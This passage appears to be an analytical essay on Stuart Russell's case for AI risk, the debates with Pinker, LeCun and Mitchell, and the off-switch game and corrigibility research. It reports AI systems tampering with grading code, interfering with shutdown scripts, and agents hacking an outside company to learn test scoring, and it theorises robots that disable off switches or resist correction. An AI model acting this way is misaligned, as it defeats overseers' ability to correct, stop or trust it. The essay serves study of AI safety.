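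Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known experiment on whether the feeds made people more extreme. They moved a large sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but the researchers found no significant change in their political polarisation. The experiment doesn't refute Russell, because three months is short and Facebook had by then dropped the objective he was criticising. The most alarming part of his example is still a plausible hypothesis, but he was wrong to present it as an observed result.

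### Answers to people who dismissed the problem

Russell devoted a chapter, "The Not-So-Great AI Debate", to the reasons other researchers had given for not worrying about AI risk. He thought some were hardly worth refuting, such as the remark that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. He answered the following ones more carefully.

Russell reported that the most common reply among AI researchers was that people could always switch the machine off. He answered that a superintelligent machine would have thought of that too. In the article he compared the plan to beating AlphaGo, DeepMind's champion program for the board game Go, "just by putting stones on the right squares". The rules allow it, but AlphaGo is the better player. This is a good answer for a machine that already outclasses people, but it doesn't apply to the weaker machines that would presumably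 come first. Russell accepted as much when he told Pinker that "we would probably get some early warnings", though much would then depend on whether people acted on them.

Another reply was that superintelligence is too far off to worry about. Andrew Ng, who had worked with Russell on inverse reinforcement learning, compared the worry to fearing overpopulation on Mars. Russell answered that the time to start depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would propose waiting until 2068 to start work on a solution. He also thought Ng's comparison misleading, because no one was trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas governments and companies were spending enormous sums on more capable AI. A closer parallel would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering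 what people would breathe.

In 2016 Russell had answered a version of this reply that relied on a survey. Oren Etzioni had asked AI researchers when they expected superintelligence, and many, including Russell, chose "more than 25 years". Etzioni called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that these experts saw no threat. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review, Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe objected that a date more than 25 years away is no reason to ignore a catastrophe. They added that Etzioni could just as well have reported that 75 percent of experts thought superintelligent AI inevitable.

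The asteroid comparison has a weakness, because astronomers would know what they had to deflect, while in 2019 nobody knew how a superintelligent machine would work. LeCun said that until somebody had at least the beginnings of a design, "we are arguing about the sex of angels". Russell replied that the details didn't matter, because the danger comes from the general plan of optimising a fixed objective, and people can see it in advance without knowing how a future machine will optimise so well. His reply is sound if future machines follow that plan, so the argument depends on the first premise more than it seems to.

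Etzioni had also accused Hawking and Musk of Luddism, comparing them to weavers who threw their shoes into the looms. Russell called this bizarre, because Turing, Wiener, Good and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, had all raised concerns, and nobody could say that they feared computers out of ignorance. He added that nuclear engineers who insist on controlling a fission reaction are not against electricity. He also repeated his point from 2014 that a disaster could cause people to lose the benefits of AI, citing nuclear power as evidence. After Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, several countries abandoned nuclear power or planned to, and the capacity added each year from 1991 to 2010 was about a tenth of the level just before Chernobyl.

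Like Russell, Pinker regretted the decline of nuclear power, but he drew the opposite lesson from it. He thought fear had done more harm than the accidents, since Three Mile Island killed nobody, and coal and oil kill more people every day than Chernobyl did. He argued that people like Russell might bring about the loss they warned of by frightening the public about AI. This objection is about the harm done by talking about a danger, which is irrelevant to whether the danger exists.

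Some opponents denied that superhuman AI was possible or even meaningful. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argued that "smarter than humans" means nothing because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, so by Kelly's reasoning humans are not smarter than chimpanzees. Yet chimpanzees survive only because humans allow it. A 2016 report from AI100, a long-running Stanford study, described a "race of superhuman robots" as probably not even possible. Russell compared this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He suspected that his colleagues were reacting out of tribalism, defending their field against what they saw as an attack.

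### Leslie and Mitchell: could anything so destructive be intelligent?

David Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, reviewed the book harshly in *Nature* in October 2019. He found Russell's account of intelligence "dizzyingly inconsistent" and thought Russell had failed to show that a "second intelligent species" would ever arrive. His main target was Russell's definition, under which a machine is intelligent if its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. Leslie considered this a blinkered view that economists and programmers like because they can turn it into formulas. He thought it led to absurd examples in which "one struggles to identify any intelligence": a household robot that roasts the cat for a hungry child, a system that gives everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and the machine that suffocates humanity to save the oceans.

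Leslie rejected the notion of intelligence behind the standard model, and he doubted that the field would succeed. The first objection is mostly about the word "intelligent". Russell told Pinker, who had made a similar complaint, that they could drop the word and talk about a "superoptimizer" instead. A machine that finds and uses a catalyst no chemist had thought of is just as dangerous whether or not Leslie calls it intelligent. Russell was less persuasive on the second objection. He argued that nobody had given evidence that superhuman machines were impossible, and that betting against human ingenuity was unwise, but these points don't show that such machines will exist.

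Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who had just published her own introduction to AI for general readers, replied to Russell's op-ed in the *New York Times* later the same month. Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, took up his example of a climate control system that restores carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level by reducing the human population to zero. Her objection was more substantial than Leslie's. She argued that Russell imagined a machine with the full range of human intelligence and a computer's speed and precision, but without common sense. Such a combination may be impossible, she argued, because human intelligence is a tightly integrated system in which emotions, social judgment and even apparent biases may all be necessary parts.

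Mitchell borrowed an illustration from Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered "perhaps not". Human brain cells work very rapidly, but nobody can use them to add up a grocery bill, because the thinking self has no access to their operations. A thinking machine might likewise have no access to its own circuits. Mitchell also thought that no one would insert the machine's objectives. They would develop together with its intelligence as it lived among people, and common sense and human values would temper them.

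This directly contradicts the first premise, at least for machines as general as people, and also removes the grounds for the third. Russell replied to such arguments with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. A self-driving car will take any address as its destination, and making it a better driver will not make it refuse addresses divisible by 17. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society to achieve its goals without understanding the problems it was causing people. Russell answered that the program might understand them perfectly well, but if its objective leaves them out, "They are none of its concern."

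The reply shows that Brooks had confused knowing what people want with caring about it. But Mitchell could accept that distinction. Her claim was about how minds of a certain kind come to exist, and the behaviour of a self-driving car is no evidence about that. She admitted that she had no proof ("I can't prove it"), and she thought such a machine would take many decades, if not centuries. Neither she nor Russell had a general-purpose AI to examine, so in 2019 their dispute depended on which analogy seemed closer. They met again in February 2021 on the Munk Debates podcast, where Russell argued that the quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks of our time (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates*, 2021).

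### Pinker: no engineer would be so foolish

Unlike Mitchell, Pinker accepted that goals and intelligence are separate. He remarked that Hume had said so and that "orthogonality thesis" was a fancy name for the idea. But he drew the opposite conclusion from it, that since intelligence doesn't bring any particular goal with it, a machine won't have the goal of dominating people unless somebody gives it that goal.

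He called it a fallacy that an intelligent system must seek to survive, noting that his iPhone does nothing to stop him dropping it in the toilet and that a bee will die to defend its colony. Neither example weakens Russell's premise much. A phone doesn't plan, so it can't recognize threats to its goals. A bee does plan in a loose sense, or evolution has shaped it to act as if it did, but its death serves its goal. Russell claimed only that a machine would protect itself when its objective required it to. The coffee robot would also sacrifice itself if that were the surest way to deliver the coffee.

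Pinker's other objection was that Russell's scenarios are self-refuting. As *Prospect* quoted him, they require people gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI, "yet so idiotic that they would give it control of the universe" without testing it. They also require an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains but too dim to understand what people asked for. Pinker argued that even stupid artefacts serve several goals. A car is for getting from A to B, but its makers also fit brakes and a catalytic converter.

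Russell replied that several goals still amount to one objective. Whenever a machine has to choose, it must trade its goals against each other, which produces a ranking of possible futures from better to worse. A car designer who adds safety and clean air to speed has a better ranking, but it still gives no weight to anything the designer forgot. I think Russell clearly wins this exchange.

The dispute over testing was harder to settle. Russell pointed out that Intel had tested its Pentium chip's arithmetic on billions of examples and still missed a fault that made some answers wrong. To test a superintelligent machine, engineers would have to simulate the whole world and every use the machine might make of it. Pinker replied that the complexity that prevents engineers from foreseeing everything would also prevent the machine from outwitting everyone, because it too would have to learn about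 people and physics through slow experiments. He was right that the scenarios tend to assume that only the humans have bad luck. But a machine can do great harm without a flawless plan, as a company or an army can.

Russell and Pinker were closer on the likely outcome than their tone suggested. Russell said he didn't think it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected people either to learn how to make it safe or, after some early warnings, to restrict it severely, but he argued that they would do neither unless somebody described how it could fail. Pinker worried that talented people would waste their efforts on a remote possibility when they could be working on climate change or pandemics. He said that with odds that small, one might as well guard against the evolution of "toxic killer gerbils". Russell asked whether he would still say so if the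 world were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding them.

### LeCun and the coffee robot

The argument over self-preservation began in September 2019, when LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American. They argued that humans and other animals evolved a survival instinct, which gives rise to the impulse to dominate, and that AI has neither because it never had to evolve. When LeCun posted the article on Facebook, Russell responded with his coffee robot example, and Bengio joined in and more or less moderated the discussion.

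LeCun said he understood the point about instrumental goals perfectly well, but thought it mattered only in "a fantasy world" where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and foolish enough to leave out the safeguards. He therefore accepted that a badly specified machine could have a reason to protect itself, but he rejected the premise that people would fail to specify it well enough, and gave five reasons for his confidence.

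The first objection was that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has brought the coffee. This is true of an errand, which ends. The Next Web (2019) treated the robot as another version of Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, but that machine never finishes, because there are always more paperclips to make. Many of the jobs people would want a powerful machine to do, such as running a power grid, don't end either.

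LeCun's second reason was that designers would add safeguard terms to the objective. Suppose that, in the model, they subtract a penalty *h* for disabling a person. Pressing the button then yields 1 − *h*, so the robot leaves the person alone as long as *h* is larger than *p*. Zador similarly argued that attacking people is risky because they might retaliate. If retaliation would stop the robot with probability *r*, pressing the button yields 1 − *r*, and the robot should refrain when *r* is larger than *p*. Both men were right that Russell's result depends on the robot being able to press the button without penalty or risk.

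But Zador then suggested that an all-powerful robot could instead put "an impenetrable forcefield around the off switch". Russell answered that this was one of the things he was trying to avoid. A force field harms nobody, so the penalty doesn't apply, and the robot's expected reward is 1 again. Designers could also penalise force fields, then locked doors and hidden copies, but they would have to list every route before the machine found it. The safeguard covers only the dangers they list, and the original question was whether that list can ever be complete.

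LeCun's third reason was that people would be able to change the objective when something went wrong, as they do with laws. He thought this would be easier with machines than with people, because engineers can rewrite a machine directly. Russell's argument implies that a machine with a fixed objective would resist such a change, as it would resist being switched off, because either would stop it from pursuing that objective. LeCun didn't really answer this. He relied on his remaining reasons, that any machine is physically vulnerable and that a second machine built only to stop the first would always beat it, since specialised machines beat general ones. Bengio understood Russell to be worried that the defending machine would be armed and might also have a faulty objective.

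Russell also gave an example of correction coming too late. Following the computer designer Danny Hillis, he described fossil-fuel companies as machines that maximise a fixed objective, profit. He said they had foreseen global warming decades ago and outmanoeuvred everyone who tried to stop them. Pinker, hearing the same example the following year, preferred a simpler explanation, that people like energy and nobody had made them pay for the damage. LeCun said that society's methods for correcting companies and governments "occasionally" fail, and called this a more immediate existential threat than AI. This fits poorly with his argument that the same methods will be enough for AI.

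Bengio suspected that much of the disagreement was about how much risk to accept. LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of fixing the problem, but Russell was not, given the stakes. At the end, LeCun agreed that nobody can foresee all the effects of an objective and that objectives must therefore be open to correction. But he doubted that anyone would accidentally build a system both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to correct.

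He also wrote that essentially no AI system of 2019 was autonomous, a point that has aged better than his five reasons. Engineers trained each system in advance to optimise an objective, and it then carried out its task "with no regards to the objective". It couldn't invent a new strategy, so it couldn't decide to disable anybody.

### The argument and the AI systems of 2025 and 2026

Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and AI agents, fit the first premise only in part. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text, then train it further by rewarding answers that people rate highly or that pass automatic checks. People choose these fixed objectives, so the standard model still describes the training. But unlike the coffee robot, the finished model doesn't store the objective and use it to choose actions. The goals it pursues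 at any moment depend on the tendencies that training has left in it and on the instructions it has been given.

Russell had not expected general abilities to come from language models. In 2020 he told Pinker that deep learning, the method behind them, did not by itself have what general intelligence needs, and that the field would "hit a wall" unless it brought back older work on reasoning and planning. Language models differ from the machines in his book, which are planners with an explicit goal. A language model has absorbed a great deal of common sense from human writing, much as Mitchell predicted a general intelligence would have to, and it would certainly know that people object to suffocating. But nobody wrote down what it is trying to do, so nobody can look that up, and it may be harder to check than a system whose stated objective is wrong.

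The evidence for the second premise has become much stronger. In *reward hacking*, a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reported in 2025 that some of the latest models did this on programming tasks, for instance by tampering with the code meant to grade them. When METR asked one of the models whether such behaviour matched what the user wanted, it answered no. This is a problem for Brooks and Mitchell, because the model's understanding did not prevent the behaviour. It is also a small-scale example of what Russell meant by problems that are none of the machine's concern.

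Evidence on whether AI systems resist being switched off is harder to interpret. In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies AI risks, found that some language models working through simple maths problems would interfere with a script that was about to shut them down. A few did so even when told to allow the shutdown, though clearer instructions made this much rarer. This resembles the coffee robot's behaviour, but the models may not have reasoned about their own survival. Training rewards models for finishing tasks, so they may have treated the script as just another obstacle.

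In another well-known test, researchers told a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs, then showed it a company email saying that the company was about to shut it down because of that goal. The neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton concluded that such systems "want to survive like we do". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) questioned this conclusion, noting that the email had also explained how the chatbot could copy itself to another server. When the magazine's writer asked Hinton whether the model had a survival instinct, he fell back on the instrumental argument about agents that can create subgoals.

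The criticism is fair if the test is taken as evidence of an instinct, because the researchers supplied both the motive and the means, but Russell never claimed that models have such an instinct. By telling the model that nothing else mattered, the researchers gave it a single fixed objective, which it would otherwise have lacked. The test is therefore some evidence that a capable model given such an objective will behave as the fourth premise predicts, but very little evidence that models have such objectives in ordinary use.

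A more serious case came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and OpenAI both published reports in August. According to METR, the agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Nobody had asked them to attack an outside company, and they appear to have done it as a means to that end. The case supports the premise that people fail to state what they want, and the broader idea that a system will take harmful steps nobody asked for if they help with its task. It also supports the premise that a wrong objective does more damage in a more capable machine, since these agents were able to break into a real company.

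The incident is weaker support for Russell's conclusion. OpenAI was able to contain the agents, and METR's explanation involves the score, not a wish to stay switched on. LeCun could call this another fault that engineers found and will fix, like the early jetliners that lost their wings. But OpenAI worked out only afterwards that its own agents were responsible. That is closer to Wiener's fear in 1960, that people would learn too late that they ought to switch a machine off, than to a robot that disables its owner while fetching coffee. Russell has kept to his diagnosis. In August 2026 Air Mail's *The View from Here* reported that he still saw the way people think about these machines as the biggest challenge.

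## The proposed remedy: machines that are unsure of their objective

Russell blamed the fixed objective for the danger, so he proposed that designers stop supplying one. In *Human Compatible* he described a machine that tries to give people what they want but starts out unsure what that is. Such a machine would have reason to ask questions, accept correction and let people switch it off. He and his colleagues at Berkeley had already proved a version of the claim about switching off in a small mathematical model. Critics have mostly accepted the proof but disputed its assumptions.

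### The three principles

Russell put the proposal into three principles, which in slightly different words are:

1. A machine has one objective, which is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, it does not know what those preferences are.
3. It learns about them, ultimately, from human behaviour.

Russell wrote these principles as guidance for designers. Unlike the laws in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, they are not meant to be programmed into machines as commands.

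In the first principle, *preferences* covers everything a person cares about, "arbitrarily far into the future", including the colour of the sky. Because the machine's only objective is to satisfy these preferences, it gives weight to its own survival only where that helps people.

The second principle changes what an instruction means. A robot built on the standard model treats "fetch the coffee" as its whole purpose, while one built on Russell's principles treats the words as evidence that somebody would like some coffee, and still has to consider what else that person might care about. Russell also wanted the machine to give some probability, however small, to every logically possible preference. Under Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, a possibility that starts at zero stays at zero, so a machine that had ruled out a person's true preferences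 at the start could never learn them.

Under the third principle, a machine learns about people's preferences, which it can't observe, from their behaviour. Russell counted any choice between options as behaviour, so speaking and doing nothing both qualify. The principle also gives the machine a reason to pay attention to people, since they are its only way of finding out its objective.

### From watching people to working with them

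The third principle relies on inverse reinforcement learning, the method of inferring a reward from behaviour. Russell had worked on it since 1998. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, identified two flaws in having a robot simply watch a person, work out the person's reward function and adopt it.

Inverse reinforcement learning has two flaws. The obvious one is that a robot that watches someone make coffee in the morning will learn to want coffee itself, when its objective should be to get the person what the person wants. The second, which is harder to fix, is that the method assumes the person is doing the task as efficiently as possible, as if no robot were there. But making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps, show the robot where the spare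 coffee is and let it try, even if the first cups were undrinkable.

The paper therefore made the robot a partner instead of an onlooker, in a model that researchers now usually call an *assistance game*. The two players, a human and a robot, receive the same reward at every step. The reward depends on the state of the world, on what each player does, and on a quantity θ (theta) that stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot has only a *prior*, a probability distribution over its possible values, which it revises as it sees what the human does. A solution is a pair of strategies, one for each player, that earns the highest expected total reward. Nobody has to program the human to teach or the robot to learn, because both get more reward if they do. Alan Fern and colleagues had published a similar model in 2014, but they treated the human as part of the robot's surroundings,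 so their human had no incentive to teach.

In one of the paper's examples, a human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth 0.52 to the human and a staple 0.48, but the robot starts out treating every possible ratio as equally likely. If she were alone, she would do best to make two paperclips, worth 1.04, because one of each is worth only 1. But a robot that assumes she is choosing as if she were alone will conclude that she prefers paperclips, perhaps strongly, and will make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, but the robot responds with 50 of each, worth 50. A person's best choice can therefore change when a robot is watching, and a robot that assumes otherwise will misread people.

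Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that assistance games reduce to a problem with a single decision maker. This is exponentially easier than the general problem of two players who know different things, but it can still be very difficult. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) used the fact that the human already knows everything relevant to reduce the computation by another exponential factor, and they also allowed for humans who aren't perfectly rational. In the larger problems they could then solve, the human taught the robot, which recognised the teaching, and the human got more of what she wanted.

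### The off-switch game

The coffee robot disabled the person because she might switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), presented at the main international AI conference the following year, examines what a robot would do if it were unsure of its objective.

The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is *U*. It doesn't know *U*, but it has a probability distribution over its possible values. It has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human, which has an expected value of E[*U*], the average of *U* over the robot's distribution. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait, leaving the human free to allow the action or press the off switch.

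Suppose that the human is rational and knows what the action is worth to her. She will allow it if *U* is positive and press the switch if *U* is negative, so she gets the larger of *U* and 0, written max(*U*, 0). Deferring to her is therefore worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. Since max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* or 0, its average can't be lower than E[*U*] or 0, and the robot never loses by deferring. It strictly gains whenever it assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

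For example, suppose the robot thinks that *U* could be anything from −40 to +60, with every value equally likely. Acting at once is worth 10, the midpoint. If the robot defers, there is a 60 percent chance that *U* is positive, in which case it averages 30, and a 40 percent chance that the human presses the switch and gets 0. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The robot expects the action to do good, but it does better by leaving the decision to her, because she will stop it when it would do harm.

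The robot gains by deferring because the human knows something it doesn't. Decision theorists have long known that free information can't make a rational decision maker worse off on average, and the off-switch result is a case of that theorem. The result depends on the robot treating the human's choice as information. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing from her choice, so deferring would never beat the better of the other two options. The coffee robot was in this position because Russell's calculation represented the person only as a probability *p* of interruption.

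Human mistakes weaken this result. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*. When the action is good, she allows it only with probability 1 − *e*, so that part of the value falls from 18 to 18(1 − *e*). When the action is bad, she allows it with probability *e*. Bad actions make up 40 percent of cases, with an average loss of 20, so these mistakes subtract 8*e*. In total, deferring is worth 18 − 26*e*, which is more than 10 only while *e* is below 8/26, or about 0.31. If she makes mistakes more often than that, the robot does better by going ahead without her.

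| The robot's choice | Expected value if *U* runs from −40 to 60 | Expected value if *U* runs from 5 to 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | 10 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a human who never errs | 18 | 10 |
| Defer to a human who errs 20 percent of the time | 12.8 | 8 |
| Defer to a human who errs 40 percent of the time | 7.6 | 6 |

Ignoring an off switch isn't always a defect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give her an off switch, and the car should ignore her if she finds one.

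The paper used a more forgiving model of error, in which the human mostly goes wrong when little is at stake. If the robot's belief is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of deferring over its next best choice is

σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| P(*C*).

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action worth *U*, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with *U*, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring is attractive when the robot is very unsure and the human can tell good actions from bad ones, but unattractive when the robot already expects a large benefit or harm and the human often overrules it for no good reason. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) dropped the bell curve and this model of error as typically unrealistic, and found that five statistics determine the robot's choice for any belief and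 any pattern of human mistakes.

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. More uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less able to choose well, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from, as a very capable machine would. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making a robot as unsure as possible.

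### When every possibility looks good to the machine

Now suppose the robot believes that *U* lies between 5 and 15. Acting at once is worth 10, as before. A human who never errs will always allow the action, so deferring to her is also worth 10. If she errs at all, deferring is worth 10(1 − *e*), and the robot does better by ignoring her. The robot is still unsure how good the action is, but it has no doubt that the action is good. So uncertainty about the objective gives the robot a reason to defer only if the robot thinks the action might do harm. If its belief is wrong and the true value is, say, −40, it will act anyway and cause that harm.

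The main technical objections each describe a way for a robot to end up in this position. The earliest came in *Corrigibility* (2015), before the off-switch game. The paper, by Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky of MIRI and Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute, introduced the term "corrigible" for a system that cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it. Such a system lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, and it doesn't deceive them. It repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and it ensures that any new systems it builds are corrigible.

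Soares and colleagues first tried adding a reward for shutting down when somebody presses a button. If the reward is too small, the agent will work to keep people away from the button. If it is too large, the agent will try to get them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. The agent leaves the button alone only if it values shutting down and continuing to run exactly equally, and then it merely has no preference about whether anybody presses it. The off-switch game improved on this by giving the robot a positive reason to keep the switch working.

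But *Corrigibility* had already considered uncertainty about the objective and rejected it as a solution. Suppose that programmers tell an agent to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction, and leave it unsure what brings satisfaction. They expect to be able to correct any alarming behaviour by telling it that they are dissatisfied. The agent would want to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people, because it values drugging people at somewhere between 5 and 15. It would accept correction about which drug to use, but not about the rule that led it to drugs.

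*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), which MIRI supported, turned this into a calculation using a programming error. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one. The risky action is worth 2 in half of all cases and −50 in the other half, and only the human knows which case they are in. There is a 10 percent chance that a programmer typed a plus sign instead of a minus, which makes the robot value the bad case at +54. The faulty robot values the risky action at either 2 or 54, so it prefers that action to the safe one whatever the human says. A faulty robot meets the bad case 5 percent of the time, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the human can expect to lose overall whatever she does. An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores that too.

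Carey then made the robot shut down automatically on command, without first working out whether it should. This raised the human's expected gain to 0.9, but only until Carey gave the robot a way to bypass the point where she could give the command. He concluded that a shutdown mechanism should be a small, separate module that programmers can check line by line and that works even when the rest of the system is wrong. He thought it quite feasible to describe such a system as an assistance game, but argued that the off-switch theorems, which assume that the robot has the right beliefs, are "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

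The best-known objection applies even if the code contains no mistakes. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an essay from the MIRI side of the debate, grants that a robot unsure of its objective may do better by letting humans take over than by acting on a guess. But the essay points out that the robot would do even better to learn everything it can from them first and then act for itself. Once it has finished learning, it has no more reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to avoid being shut down now.

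In the earlier example, the robot whose estimates run from −40 to 60 could have a fourth option, which is to keep the human away from the switch, learn *U* by watching her, and then act only if *U* is positive. If learning *U* doesn't reduce the payoff, this option is also worth 18, as much as deferring to a perfect human and more than deferring to one who makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues listed as an important limitation that, in their game, the human's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information. They wrote that if the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide.

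This does little damage if the robot learns what people actually want, because it will then refrain from harmful actions on its own. The danger comes if it learns something else. According to the essay, any prior that people know how to write down will probably lead a superintelligence that has seen all the evidence to a goal very far from human values. It would then resist changes to its prior just as the coffee robot resists changes to its objective. Making the robot believe that it can't learn from people's behaviour doesn't help either, because it would then have no reason to think that people's decisions were any better than its own.

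### Russell's replies

In 2017, Smitha Milli and colleagues at CHAI, including Russell, proposed an answer to part of the problem of wrong beliefs. A robot would follow orders for a trial period while checking how well its model predicts them, and if the predictions were poor, it would defer from then on. Carey thought this would help when the robot was wrong only about human preferences. But he described a robot that can't tell two of the human's actions apart, records both as the same action and so scores its own predictions as perfect. If one of those actions is an order to shut down, the robot will never learn to obey it.

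Russell argued directly with Yudkowsky in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (October 2022). Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog, had explained MIRI's objection with the example of a machine whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The machine would willingly ask people which colour they liked, then kill them and start making the paperclips.

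Russell thought the example unfair. He wrote that the machine in it is "100% certain of a very bad U", which could happen only if somebody gave it a prior in which humans want paperclips in one of three colours and every other possibility has probability zero. A designer who followed his principles would never do that. He added that even if the prior excluded the truth, it might include something very close. In his view, a machine that gave people 99.9 percent of what they could have had would still do far better for them than they could do for themselves.

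He also rejected Alexander's complaint that CHAI had only replaced the difficulty of writing down human values with that of writing down a rule for learning them. If someone asks for the square root of a trillion-digit number, he argued, an algorithm and a proof that it works are real progress. He also denied that a machine could safely plan to resist human control while it learned. Continuing to observe is itself an action, and unless it is guaranteed to be harmless, the machine can't be sure that people would allow it, so it has the usual reason to ask them.

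Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is probably much simpler than the preferences themselves. On deference, he answered that a machine stops learning once it no longer expects to find evidence worth the trouble, even if it is still uncertain, and from then on acts on whatever average of possibilities it has left. He argued that a machine with an imperfect learning rule would prevent people from shutting it down, while one with a perfect rule would never need to be shut down.

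Alexander declined to pick a winner, but thought the dispute depended on whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody could correct. This seems right, since Russell's proof assumes that the truth is among the possibilities the machine considers, and Yudkowsky wanted a safeguard for cases where it isn't. Russell's remedy for those cases, a prior that rules nothing out, would be very hard to build. As Carey had pointed out, no computer can reason through every possible world and every possible set of values, so programmers would have to use shortcuts, and each shortcut could exclude something important.

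Russell's remark about 99.9 percent is also less reassuring than it sounds. He measured the error by how much worse off people would end up, which assumes that a small mistake about preferences leads to a small loss. But as he explained on Edge.org in 2014, an optimiser that leaves out a few variables may push them to extremes, so a small mistake could lead to a large loss.

He has since supported a different kind of safeguard. In *TI pioneer*, a recent interview with ERR Novaator, the science site of Estonia's public broadcaster, he called a universal kill switch for AI agents technically difficult but essential. It would need a cryptographic shutdown code that a dangerous model couldn't crack, disable or delete when copying itself. This is closer to Carey's separate module than to the off-switch game, where the robot leaves the switch alone because it expects that to benefit the human.

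### Is behaviour good evidence, and are preferences the right target?

Even a machine that rules out no preferences needs a rule for inferring what people want from what they do. If the rule is wrong, more evidence will make the machine more confident in the wrong answer.

Most researchers use a rule called *Boltzmann rationality*, which makes the probability that a person picks an option proportional to exp(β*V*), where *V* is the option's expected value to that person and β measures how reliable the person is. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best option. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues objected in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that human mistakes are systematic, not random noise around the best choice. People fear losses more than they value equal gains, misjudge very high and very low probabilities, and choose differently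 when the same question is reworded. Micah Carroll worked at Berkeley and had studied recommender systems with Russell.

A machine could try to learn people's biases and preferences together, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cited a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that shows how this can fail. Someone who keeps losing at chess may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well. Both explanations fit every game equally well, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring simpler explanations is not enough to rule out the absurd one. The machine needs assumptions about how people think, which it can't get from behaviour alone.

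Even a perfectly rational human's actions can leave a robot unsure of her goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers an action that is a best choice under two different goals. Suppose a shopper buys vegetables. She may be cooking for vegetarians, who need vegetables, or for guests who would be just as happy with meat. If a robot initially thinks the two equally likely, and assumes that in the second case she would pick either food half the time, seeing her buy vegetables should raise its probability that she is cooking for vegetarians only to two thirds, however rational she is. The paper connects this limit with incorrigibility and looks for a way around it in the two-sided teaching that assistance games were meant to encourage, in which the human chooses an action to inform the robot about her goal.

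Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' larger objection was that preferences are the wrong target even if a machine could read them perfectly. They argued that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, often at the moment of choosing. A person may be unable to rank a career against a friendship on a single scale, and may want different things next year. The formal assistance game cannot represent this, since θ is fixed from the start and the human knows it. The game also includes only one human, while Russell's first principle covers everybody, and people's preferences conflict.

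*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if people form preferences partly through dealing with AI systems, a system can satisfy their preferences by changing them. A standard based only on satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that succeeds by shaping what they want. This is awkward for Russell because he makes a similar complaint about social media. His definition of preferences is broad enough to include a wish not to be manipulated, but then the machine has to work out whether to count a person's preferences from before or after the manipulation.

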